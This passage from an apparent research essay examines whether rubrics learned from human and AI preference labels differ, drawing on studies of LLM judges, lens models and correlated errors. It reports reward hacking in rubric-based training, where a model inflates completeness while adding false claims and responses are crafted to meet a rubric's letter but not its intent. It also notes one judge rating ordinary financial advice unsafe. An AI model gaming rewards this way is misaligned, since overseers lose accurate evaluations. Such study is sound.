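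The single decision tree did worst. A tree checks one vote at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the verdict. If the tree is to reproduce majority vote over an odd number d of criteria, it must check at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A before reaching a leaf that returns A, since otherwise the unchecked votes could all go to B. At most (d − 1)/2 votes then remain unchecked, so each such leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. A wins in 2^(d−1) combinations, so the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves.

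With 29 criteria, a decision tree that counts votes needs 16,384 leaves, but a tree for priority vote needs only 59. Any tree small enough to read will therefore behave more like priority vote. An evaluator who wants a short list of if-then rules gets a different decision procedure from one who counts votes, even if both use the same criteria.

### Different rubrics from the same labels

Changing the model can also change which criteria end up in the rubric. On PRISM, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each learned a rubric from the same labels. When each model judged new pairs using its own rubric, accuracy was 65.7% for DeepSeek and 66.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

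The top criteria in the two lists have little in common. DeepSeek's include showing understanding of the user's concern, considering relationships and fully embodying a character. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice about cash flow and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe.

Clifford and colleagues picked this example because the accuracies were so close. It shows that two quite different rubrics can predict equally well, but not how often that happens or whether the choice of model caused the difference between them. Several criteria look as if they came from a single conversation, and the method picks criteria partly at random, so running DeepSeek twice might also produce two different lists. The study has a repeat-run baseline for annotators but not for rubric writers.

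Xie and colleagues tested rubric writers more directly by having Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each write a rubric and then judge with all three. All three models judged better with any of the rubrics than with none. On RewardBench 2, Qwen's rubric worked best across the judges and raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.0 points. Claude was the most accurate judge, but its rubric helped the other judges less, so a model that is good at applying criteria is evidently not always especially good at writing them for others.

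Because of this result, Xie and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the writer in their main experiments, including the comparison of human and AI labels. The choice is reasonable, but they based it on two of the tests they also use to report their results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives numbers for a similar test on human preferences between generated images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge throughout:

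| Rubric writer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% |

Gemini improved just under half as much with a small open model's rubric as with its own. Gemini may write better criteria than the other two models, or it may work best with criteria in its own wording. Having GPT-5 judge with the same three rubrics would help distinguish these explanations.

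How much a rubric helps also depends on the model that applies it. A rubric that Xie and colleagues learned from human labels raised average accuracy over four tests by 1.6 points for Qwen3-14B and 4.0 points for GPT-4o. On RewardBench 2 alone, it added 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B but only 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size. With the rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% and Llama 45.4%. Most of that gap existed without the rubric, so it mainly reflects how well the models can judge rather than how they interpret the criteria.

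### Do judges see different qualities or weigh them differently?

Two judges might disagree about the vitamin D answers because only one rates GPT-4's as more accurate, or because both do but give accuracy different weight relative to brevity. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *JudgeProfile*, using 21 judge models and 50,013 pairs from 17 datasets.

Each judge picked an overall winner for every pair. In separate queries, it chose which response showed more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and factual accuracy. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses.

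Two judges agreed on the overall winner 74.0% of the time and on attributes 88.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus", meaning that judges largely agree on attributes even when they choose different winners.

However, the two percentages are measured differently. The overall winner comes from a single reading with the responses in one order. An attribute comparison counts only if both judges gave the same answer in both orders, which happened in about a quarter of cases. This filter removes many close calls and careless answers from the attribute percentage but none from the overall one.

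Cao and colleagues also measured agreement without the filter, using the 19 judges that didn't have a severe bias towards one position. Agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on the overall winner, so the difference disappeared. The 88.2% is better understood as agreement on clear cases. It is close to the 86% estimated above for the settled readings of Clifford and colleagues' models, although the methods are quite different.

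The average also hides large differences between attributes. The table shows agreement between the 19 judges, again counting only stable readings.

| Attribute | All pairs | Pairs where the two judges chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Harmfulness | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |

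Judges agree about which answer is longer whether or not they prefer the same one. On factual accuracy they agree much less when they have chosen different winners. Seeing different errors may have led them to choose differently. Alternatively, each judge may credit the answer it likes with being more accurate. The high agreement on hallucination rate, which is nearly the same idea as factual accuracy, is puzzling on either account. (Judges gave a stable answer about hallucination less often, so its figure may come from more obvious cases.)

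Cao and colleagues measured how judges weigh the attributes by fitting a regression that predicts each judge's overall winners from its attribute readings. Each judge's weights were very stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 across two halves of the data, where 1 is perfect. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Simulated judges with identical weights had a correlation of 0.94, so estimation error explains little of the difference between judges.

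The researchers then replaced each judge's own readings with the majority's and refitted the weights. The correlation was still only 0.58, so the different weights don't just come from different readings. For instance, Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

When two judges had stable readings on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the weights judges give to attributes matter, though some of these disagreements could come from noise in the single overall verdict.

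Another check suggests that readings matter at least as much as weights. The fitted regressions predicted 82.2% of the judges' overall choices. Giving each judge the weights of Qwen3.5-27B lowered this to 79.9%, while replacing its readings lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues caution against comparing the two drops directly, since replacing the readings for every pair is a bigger change than replacing one set of weights. Judges appear to differ in both their weights and their readings. They read length and style similarly but weigh them differently, and they often disagree in their readings of correctness.

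This limits what an evaluator can achieve by listing criteria. For four of the judges, Cao and colleagues took the six attributes that best predicted each dataset's labels. They then either gave the judge a rubric naming the six, or kept the judge's original readings and combined them with weights fitted to the labels.

| Judge | No adaptation | Rubric with six criteria | Six fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
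| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Fitted weights did better for three judges and about equally well for Qwen3.5-27B. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised accuracy but moved the judge's implied weights further from the weights that best fit the labels. A rubric can therefore help a judge match more labels without making it weigh the criteria as the labellers did.

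### Which criteria do judges apply alike?

The wording of a criterion seems to matter less than whether a judge can check it directly in the text. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six LLM judges the same six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's answers. Some prompts concerned violence, crime and similar harms, while others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

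The researchers report raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for more than two judges. These are the results for answers in English:

| Question about the answer | Regulated advice: alpha | Regulated advice: raw | Violence and crime: alpha | Violence and crime: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95.5% |
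| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 73.8% | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 77.2% |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 82.2% | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 53.8% |

The judges agreed about the safety of regulated advice in 73.8% of comparisons, but alpha was slightly below zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly rated them safe.

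Like kappa, alpha can fall below zero when one verdict is very common. If five judges called every answer safe and the sixth called every answer unsafe, 67% of pairs of judges would agree, but two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set would agree 72% of the time, so alpha would be negative.

Alpha can be low even when judges interpret a criterion the same way. In comparisons about regulated advice, they agreed on refusal 99.8% of the time, but alpha was only 0.40 because there were almost no refusals. When a behavior is that rare, a few disputed cases can lower alpha sharply.

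The gap between safety and refusal matters for learned rubrics because a criterion such as "the answer is safe" may lead Claude Haiku 4.5 to reject financial advice that GPT-4o-mini accepts. Agreement on warnings was also weak for this kind of prompt (0.13), although a criterion requiring a warning that the advice is general seems more concrete. The researchers examined some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found it better at recognising suitable content than at noticing omissions.

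*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models, including some of the leading models of April 2026, with human labels to measure how much raw agreement overstates judges' performance. On MT-Bench, a test made of pairs of chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and a raw agreement of 84.9%.

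Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. If the two labels were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to ties, since the raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, which has no ties because one response is always the right choice, the same model's gap was only 5.9 points.

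Their results also show that a repeatable judge isn't necessarily a good one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, but their verdicts departed from an even split between the two positions by 12.5 and 19.2 points, respectively. Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark traits in their comparison of human and AI labellers, but they shuffled the responses, so any position bias would have added noise to every group's results instead of favouring one group.

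### Rubrics written without labels

A language model can write a rubric from the user's request alone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared such rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of responses. For each request, two people independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Neither the people nor the models saw the responses when writing the criteria.

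The pairs are deliberately hard. In many, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or has neater formatting or a more confident tone. Ordinary judges and reward models scored between 40% and 47%, worse than guessing, while systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report a 27-point gap between model-written and human-written rubrics.

They attribute the gap to requirements that the user never stated. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest stops and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. Models were good at turning explicit instructions into checks but often missed these implied needs. Generating more criteria helped little.

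The 27-point gap is much larger than the differences between model-written rubrics in the other studies, but the choice of pairs probably exaggerates it. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which superficial qualities favor the wrong answer, and a generic rubric is likely to fail on those. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

*RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, found much closer agreement. On 200 training tasks, rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B gave scores broadly similar to those from human-revised rubrics, though the human-revised ones were generally stricter. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from the human-revised scores by a weighted average of 0.115, about as much as they differed across five runs of GPT-5.1 itself (0.120). If people revised a model's draft instead of writing from scratch, some of the agreement came from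 that draft.

Preference labels may make up for much of what models miss. The weighted criteria that *Support Vector Rubrics* learned from HelpSteer3's human labels did almost as well on RubricBench as human-written ones, which suggests the labels contain information about unstated needs that a model doesn't supply by itself. The learned criteria could also have done well partly because RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3.

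None of this shows that the labels have to come from people. GPT-4 might also prefer the walking tour with rest stops once it sees both answers, even if it wouldn't have thought of that criterion beforehand. Learning the same kind of rubric from AI labels on the same HelpSteer3 pairs would test this.

### Comparing the model with the label source

The studies use several measures of the effect of changing the model, and only some of them are in the same units as the effect of changing the labels.

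| What changes | What stays the same | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label source, prompts and responses | Rubric writer and judge | Average accuracy on four tests | Differs by 0.2 to 1.4 points |
| Rubric writer | Judge | Accuracy on image preferences | Differs by up to 1.7 points |
| Judge | Rubric | Average accuracy gained from the rubric | 1.6 to 4.0 points |
| Model applying a criterion | Criterion and pair | Agreement on the better response | 72.2%, against 80.5% for one model repeated |
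| Judge or majority vote | Rubric and pair | Agreement on the winner | 73.4%, or 78.4% after refinement |

In the top three rows, which all report accuracy, changing the labels had about as much effect as changing the rubric writer and somewhat less than changing the judge. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, one of them uses images, and the row for label source also includes the effects of different prompts and responses.

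The bottom two rows show how often verdicts differ, which can't be worked out from accuracy scores alone. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% with the rubric learned from human labels and 80.7% with the one learned from AI labels. With those scores, the model could be right with one rubric and wrong with the other on as few as 1.6% of the questions, if its mistakes overlap as much as possible, or as many as 37%, if they don't overlap at all.

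*Support Vector Rubrics* shows that two rubrics with nearly equal accuracy can often disagree, since exactly one of them was right on 26.8% of RubricBench pairs. The judge and majority vote disagreed about as often before refinement. If rubrics learned from human and AI labels differed that much, the label source would change many individual verdicts but barely change average accuracy.

Measuring this would require running the same judge with each rubric and counting the pairs on which its verdict changes. The baseline would be the same count for two rubrics learned from separate samples of human labels.

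## What does agreement between human and AI sources show?

Judges were about equally accurate with the rubric that Xie and colleagues learned from human labels and the one they learned from GPT-4's. That suggests a simple argument for using whichever labels are cheaper:

1. The two rubrics score alike.
2. So they contain the same criteria, with much the same weights.
3. So the label source doesn't matter.

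Equal accuracy doesn't establish the second statement, because two very different rubrics can be right equally often, as DeepSeek V3.1's and GPT-4o-mini's were on PRISM. It would be better evidence if two rubrics picked the same winner on nearly every pair. Even this wouldn't show that they contain the same criteria, because an answer that is better in one respect is often better in others too.

### Opposite weights, similar verdicts

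Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.2, while an AI model gives accuracy 0.2 and detail 0.8. In the vitamin D pair, suppose Falcon's answer is one unit more accurate and GPT-4's is two units more detailed. With the people's weights, Falcon's answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With the AI model's weights, GPT-4's answer scores higher by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4.

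How often the two sources disagree depends on how many pairs are like this one. Assume that the differences in accuracy and in detail follow normal distributions with equal variance, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The correlation between the two sources' weighted sums is then

r = (0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

and the share of pairs on which they pick the same winner is

agreement = 1 − arccos(r) / π

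Here arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. If r is 1, the angle is zero and the sources always agree. If r is 0, the angle is π/2 and they agree half the time, as they would by chance.

| Correlation between accuracy and detail | Agreement, all pairs | Pairs where the two criteria conflict | Agreement on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% | 67% | 23% |
| 0 | 66% | 50% | 31% |
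| 0.5 | 79% | 33% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 20% | 39% |

The weights are the same in every row. Agreement rises from 66% to 87% only because accuracy and detail are more strongly correlated. When one answer is better on both criteria, it wins under any positive weights, so every disagreement comes from pairs where the criteria conflict. In a dataset where the correlation is 0.8, four fifths of the pairs contain no information about the weights.

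Preference datasets probably contain many such pairs. A strong model's answer tends to be more accurate, more detailed and better organised than a weak model's, and UltraFeedback drew its answers from models of very different ability.

With more criteria, the two sources can agree on most pairs even if they use none of the same criteria. Suppose there are ten criteria, each correlated at 0.5 with every other. One source gives equal weight to the first five and ignores the rest, while the other gives equal weight to the last five and ignores the first five. The correlation between their weighted sums is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.83, so they pick the same winner in 81% of pairs.

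### Why equal weights work so well

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) describes a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks, which shows that with enough correlated predictors, almost any way of weighting them gives the same prediction. The predictors must correlate positively with one another, and each must be scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome.

Wainer then calculated how much accuracy a forecaster loses by ignoring the true weights. Suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated and each true weight could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them, Wainer gives the expected loss per predictor as 1/96 of the variance. But the average squared error of a weight spread evenly over a range of 0.5 is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the loss is about 2% per predictor. This is still modest, and Wainer notes that it is smaller when the predictors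 are correlated.

Researchers had found that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements often predicted outcomes better than the expert did. Many concluded that the formula had captured the expert's principles and removed the inconsistency. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), compared these formulas with ones whose weights had the right signs but random sizes. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome.

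| Prediction | Experts or students | Formula fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

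On average, random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, so the fitted formula's success was poor evidence that its weights matched the expert's. The same objection applies to a rubric learned from one group's labels and tested on an outside benchmark. If its criteria are sensible, the rubric may do well there however the labellers weighted them.

Equal weights sometimes do worse than fitted ones. For neurosis and psychosis, weights fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 on new patients, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

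*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for preference labels in speech. Native Japanese speakers who understood English compared pairs of synthetic Japanese versions of an English recording, with three listeners judging each pair. They chose an overall winner, then compared the versions on speaker likeness, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed.

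Huo and colleagues added up the votes on the five qualities, counting each quality equally. This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 pairs. A model that could weight each quality differently, and also used the rate of ties, reached 92.1%. The gap is only about three pairs, so it doesn't show that listeners weigh the five equally. They might care far more about emotion than about timing, and it would be hard to tell from these data. The researchers caution that the equal-weight sum may not cause the preference. Listeners also picked the overall winner before voting on the qualities, which may have nudged those votes towards it.

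Equal weights also did badly in *Support Vector Rubrics* on RubricBench. The worse answer there often looks better on the surface, so the criteria often conflict and their weights affect which answer scores higher.

### The lens model

Psychologists who study judgement have an equation that separates the ways in which two sources can agree. It comes from the work of Egon Brunswik, who thought of people as judging the world through a lens of imperfect cues. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early example, in which Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47.

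Hammond, Ledyard Tucker and others gave the model its mathematical form in 1964. For two label sources, it is

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

The terms have these meanings:

- **r** is the correlation between the two sources' judgements, such as how much better each thinks response A is than response B.
- **R₁** is the correlation between the people's judgements and the best prediction of them from a weighted sum of the listed criteria. **R₂** is the same for the AI model.
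- **G** is the correlation between those two predictions. It is 1 if the sources weigh the listed criteria in the same proportions.
- **C** is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning the parts of each source's judgements that the listed criteria fail to predict.

In Hammond's example, one side of the equation is the patients' real IQ. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, note that other researchers replace this with a second person's judgements, which is the use needed here.

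Now suppose that R₁ and R₂ are both 0.8, and consider two cases:

| Case | G | C | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, nothing else in common | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.36 = 0.64 |
| Different weights, something unlisted in common | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.64 |

With normal distributions, both cases give 72% agreement on the winner. In the second case, people and the AI model might weigh accuracy and detail differently but both favor a confident tone, which isn't on the list. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case is true.

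Karelaia and Hogarth say that C can differ from zero when the analyst leaves out a cue or when judges use a cue nonlinearly. Across 259 sets of judgements, C averaged only 0.05. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, as someone comparing two chatbot answers does, and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. But these averages come mostly from comparing judgements with real outcomes, and two labellers reading the same answers have more opportunity to share a preference for something the listed cues leave out.

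An analyst can estimate G by having a model score every response on each criterion, then fitting a formula to each source's choices. But a high G doesn't prove that the sources weight the criteria equally. In the accuracy and detail example, r is a G, and it reached 0.92 with opposite weights when the two criteria correlated at 0.8. The estimate is informative only on pairs where the criteria vary separately.

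### Agreement with a common cause

Two rubrics may also agree because the same model wrote both. *RightDiff* (2026) warns that a model shown both responses often makes up criteria afterwards to defend an intuitive preference. If the model writing the rubrics does this with both human and AI labels, both rubrics will contain its own idea of a good answer.

The method in *RightDiff* reduces this risk by having a model first list the differences between the responses without saying which it prefers. The model then writes the criteria from that list, without access to the full responses, and only afterwards applies them. However, the instructions count differences in length and formatting as immaterial unless the user asked for them. That may produce a better judge, but it would be a bad way to compare label sources, because GPT-4 Turbo and experts rewarded length and formatting to different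 degrees in MultiPref.

Rubrics learned from human and AI labels can also agree because the same judge applies them. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from several methods, averaging accuracy over four datasets and three judges. AgentEval, which uses no preference labels, reached 68.2%, and Auto-Rubric, the most accurate of the methods that learn from labels, reached 68.7%. With a gap this small, two rubrics learned from different labels can easily score alike even if the labels contributed little.

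On an average UltraFeedback prompt, only 3% of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applied, which is less than one criterion. A judge using this rubric must therefore decide most pairs by its own preferences.

The models' shared mistakes are another reason for caution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had supplied the reference answer by majority. The analysis uses a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

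n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On the pairs of responses in RewardBench, the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes.

If GPT-4 labels the pairs, Qwen writes the rubric and Claude applies it, a match between Claude's verdicts and GPT-4's labels is weaker evidence than it would be if the three models were independent. Kohli measures the correlation between models' errors but not its cause, which is likely to be similar training data.

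However, models aren't interchangeable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar answers from 18 models were. A score of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as random answers. The models scored 0.91 on overall meaning, as measured by an embedding model, but 0.34 on overlap in wording and 0.24 on use of headings. Between 2024 and 2026, models became less similar on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. These results make it less likely that every AI labeller prefers the same formatting, although how a model writes isn't the same as what it prefers.

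An embedding model may rate two rubrics as nearly identical even when they differ in ways that readers would notice. For pairs of answers, Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar the meanings were, while a sentence-by-sentence comparison had a correlation of 0.61.

Human and AI labels can agree because AI models learn from human writing and often from human preference labels. If GPT-4 agrees with people because it learned their criteria, its labels can replace theirs, at least for the kinds of question it learned from.

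Finally, the test may miss a real difference. Zhang and colleagues ran a more sensitive test, in which both people and Gemini applied rubrics to 100 RubricBench pairs. People picked the right answer 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83.0% and 54.0%. The gap appears whoever applies the rubric, so the rubrics must be its main cause. On the datasets that Roy and colleagues used, by contrast, even a rubric with almost no relevant criteria scored highest.

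### When the same verdicts are good enough

If every sensible rubric picks the same winners, then for some purposes it doesn't matter whether people and GPT-4 had different reasons for their preferences. For example, a company that wants to know whether its new chatbot is much better than the old one will get the same answer from either rubric, so it can save the cost of human labels.

Dawes gives a good example of both the strength and the limit of this reply. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition. The city's policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping an attacker against the risk of serious injury and harm to bystanders, so Hammond and a colleague suggested equal weights. This led to a bullet that had more stopping power and was safer than the existing one.

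Only eight of the bullets were on what economists call the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and risk and better on one. Any positive weights would have picked one of those eight, so the disagreement about weights didn't matter for ruling out the others. But among the eight, more stopping power always meant more risk, so the choice depended entirely on the weights.

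Training a chatbot to score highly on a rubric is a search for answers like those eight bullets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show that criteria can stop agreeing during such a search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical questions, using a strong model to grade each answer against that question's own rubric. Three leading models then compared the answers from before and after training.

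With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their scores on a seven-point scale help explain the reversal:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or disclaimer, and only 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. In ordinary answers, completeness and correctness may well rise together, since a knowledgeable model does better on both. But training rewarded completeness much more than correctness, and the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

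These rubrics didn't come from preference labels, and all the judges were AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that the imbalance in the rubrics is the cause. Still, the result is a serious problem for the developer's reply. Suppose a rubric learned from people gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2, and one learned from GPT-4 reverses those weights. The two might agree on 87% of existing pairs, yet chatbots trained on each rubric could differ noticeably.

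Similarly accurate rubrics can also differ in how easily a model can exploit them. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and had another check whether they did. The attempts succeeded 30% of the time against Auto-Rubric's criteria and 52% of the time against those from Inverse Constitutional AI, although the two methods' accuracies on ordinary pairs were within 1.2 points of each other.

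The reply is weak if the rubric is instead applied to new kinds of question, where the criteria may conflict more often. For instance, a refusal can be safe but unhelpful. The reply is also weak if the rubric is read as an account of what people value, because then the weights matter most.

### When disagreement is only noise

Two sources can also disagree when their criteria are the same, because random labelling errors lower agreement, as the noise calculation for MultiPref showed. In the lens model, such errors lower R₁ or R₂ but don't change G.

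An analyst needs to compare human-AI agreement with both the agreement between people and the agreement between AI models, because these two baselines can be far apart. Suppose people and an AI model weigh the criteria identically (G = 1) and share nothing else (C = 0), but people are less consistent (R₁ = 0.6 for people, R₂ = 0.9 for the AI model). The AI model would agree with a person on 68% of pairs, while two such AI models would agree on 80% and two people on 62%. If the analyst compared the 68% only with the 80%, it could look like a real difference between people and the AI model, even though they weigh the criteria identically.

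The choice of baseline can also change how a result looks. In the English–Japanese test set in *SpeechCritic*, all three listeners agreed on 160 comparisons and split two to one on 116, so two listeners from the same panel agreed about 72% of the time. A single listener matched the panel's majority 85.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the majority on 71.3% of most of the same comparisons, which is close to the first baseline but well below the second. Neither comparison is quite fair, because agreeing with one person is harder than agreeing with a majority, and the 85.8% is slightly too high because each listener's own vote helps form the majority.

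Noise affects the rubrics as well as the labels. The rubric writer's wording is partly random, and Clifford and colleagues found that models don't always apply a criterion the same way twice. So even two rubrics learned from the same labels will lead to some different verdicts, and only disagreement beyond that level can be due to whether humans or AI supplied the labels.

### A decisive experiment

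No study so far has separated all of these explanations, but an experiment could do so with existing methods.

Two separate panels of three people and two of three AI models label the same 6,000 pairs under the same instructions. Each panel's majority decides the label. The AI panels use six different models because one model run six times would mostly repeat its own mistakes. Each labeller also records how much better the winner is, which the lens model needs.

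Half of the pairs are ordinary ones from real conversations. The other half separate criteria that usually go together. For example, an editor might write four versions of the vitamin D answer, short and long, each with a correct and an incorrect dose, and then pair the short correct version with the long incorrect one. Some pairs in this second half should also come from real conversations, in case labellers treat edited answers differently.

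The researchers set aside 2,000 pairs of each kind for testing and draw ten samples of 300 pairs from the rest. For each sample, three rubric writers from different developers each infer one rubric from each panel's labels. Comparing the rubrics from the two human panels shows how much the criteria vary when the source of the labels stays the same. Comparing a human panel's rubric with an AI panel's, from the same sample and writer, adds only the change of source.

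Several judges apply every rubric to the test pairs, and the researchers compare the judges' verdicts with both the human and the AI labels. People should also apply some of the rubrics, as they did for RubricBench.

As a control, the rubric writers also infer rubrics from shuffled labels, where researchers have swapped the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs. Any benefit from these rubrics comes from the writer and the judge. A second control uses fully reversed labels to test whether the method follows its labels, which it didn't always do when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Because a full reversal is easy to detect, a third control should reverse only some labels, such as those for pairs whose answers differ greatly in length.

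Before collecting any data, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would still count as no difference. A small study often misses a real effect, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the sources are equivalent. The researchers might call the sources equivalent if changing the source alters fewer than 3% more verdicts than changing the panel within a source, and if the whole 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 3%.

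These invented results show how a reader could interpret the outcome. The first table gives the share of labels that the judge reproduces.

| Rubric learned from | Human labels, ordinary pairs | AI labels, ordinary pairs | Human labels, separating pairs | AI labels, separating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70% | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Shuffled labels | 70% | 75% | 53% | 60% |
| Human labels | 72% | 76% | 66% | 55% |
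| AI labels | 71% | 77% | 54% | 69% |
| Reversed human labels | 41% | 37% | 38% | 47% |

The second gives the share of verdicts that change when the judge switches from one rubric to another.

| Rubrics compared | Ordinary pairs | Separating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From two human panels | 10% | 12% |
| From two AI panels | 8% | 10% |
| From a human panel and an AI panel | 10% | 31% |

On ordinary pairs, the rubrics learned from human and AI labels score within a point of each other. Changing the source alters 10% of verdicts, compared with an average of 9% when the source stays the same. If the confidence interval for this one-point difference ran from −0.5 to 2.5 points, the sources would be equivalent for judging pairs like these. But the rubric learned from shuffled labels also scores within two points of the others, so the ordinary pairs were unlikely to reveal a difference in criteria.

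On the separating pairs, verdicts do differ depending on whether people or AI models supplied the labels. Changing the source alters 31% of verdicts, 20 points more than the average within a source. Each rubric also reproduces its own source's labels better than the other rubric does, by 12 points for people and 14 for the AI models. If one rubric were simply better written, it would probably have reproduced both sets of labels better. Noise is also a poor explanation, since the two human panels produced rubrics that mostly agreed.

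Other results would lead to different conclusions. If changing the source had altered only 12% of verdicts on the separating pairs, and the method had still detected the partial reversal, we would have good evidence that the criteria don't depend on the source. The same 12% would show very little if the method had missed the partial reversal. If the crossover had appeared with only one of the three rubric writers, the difference would depend on the writer as well as the labels, and the researchers would need to test more writers before generalizing about people and AI.
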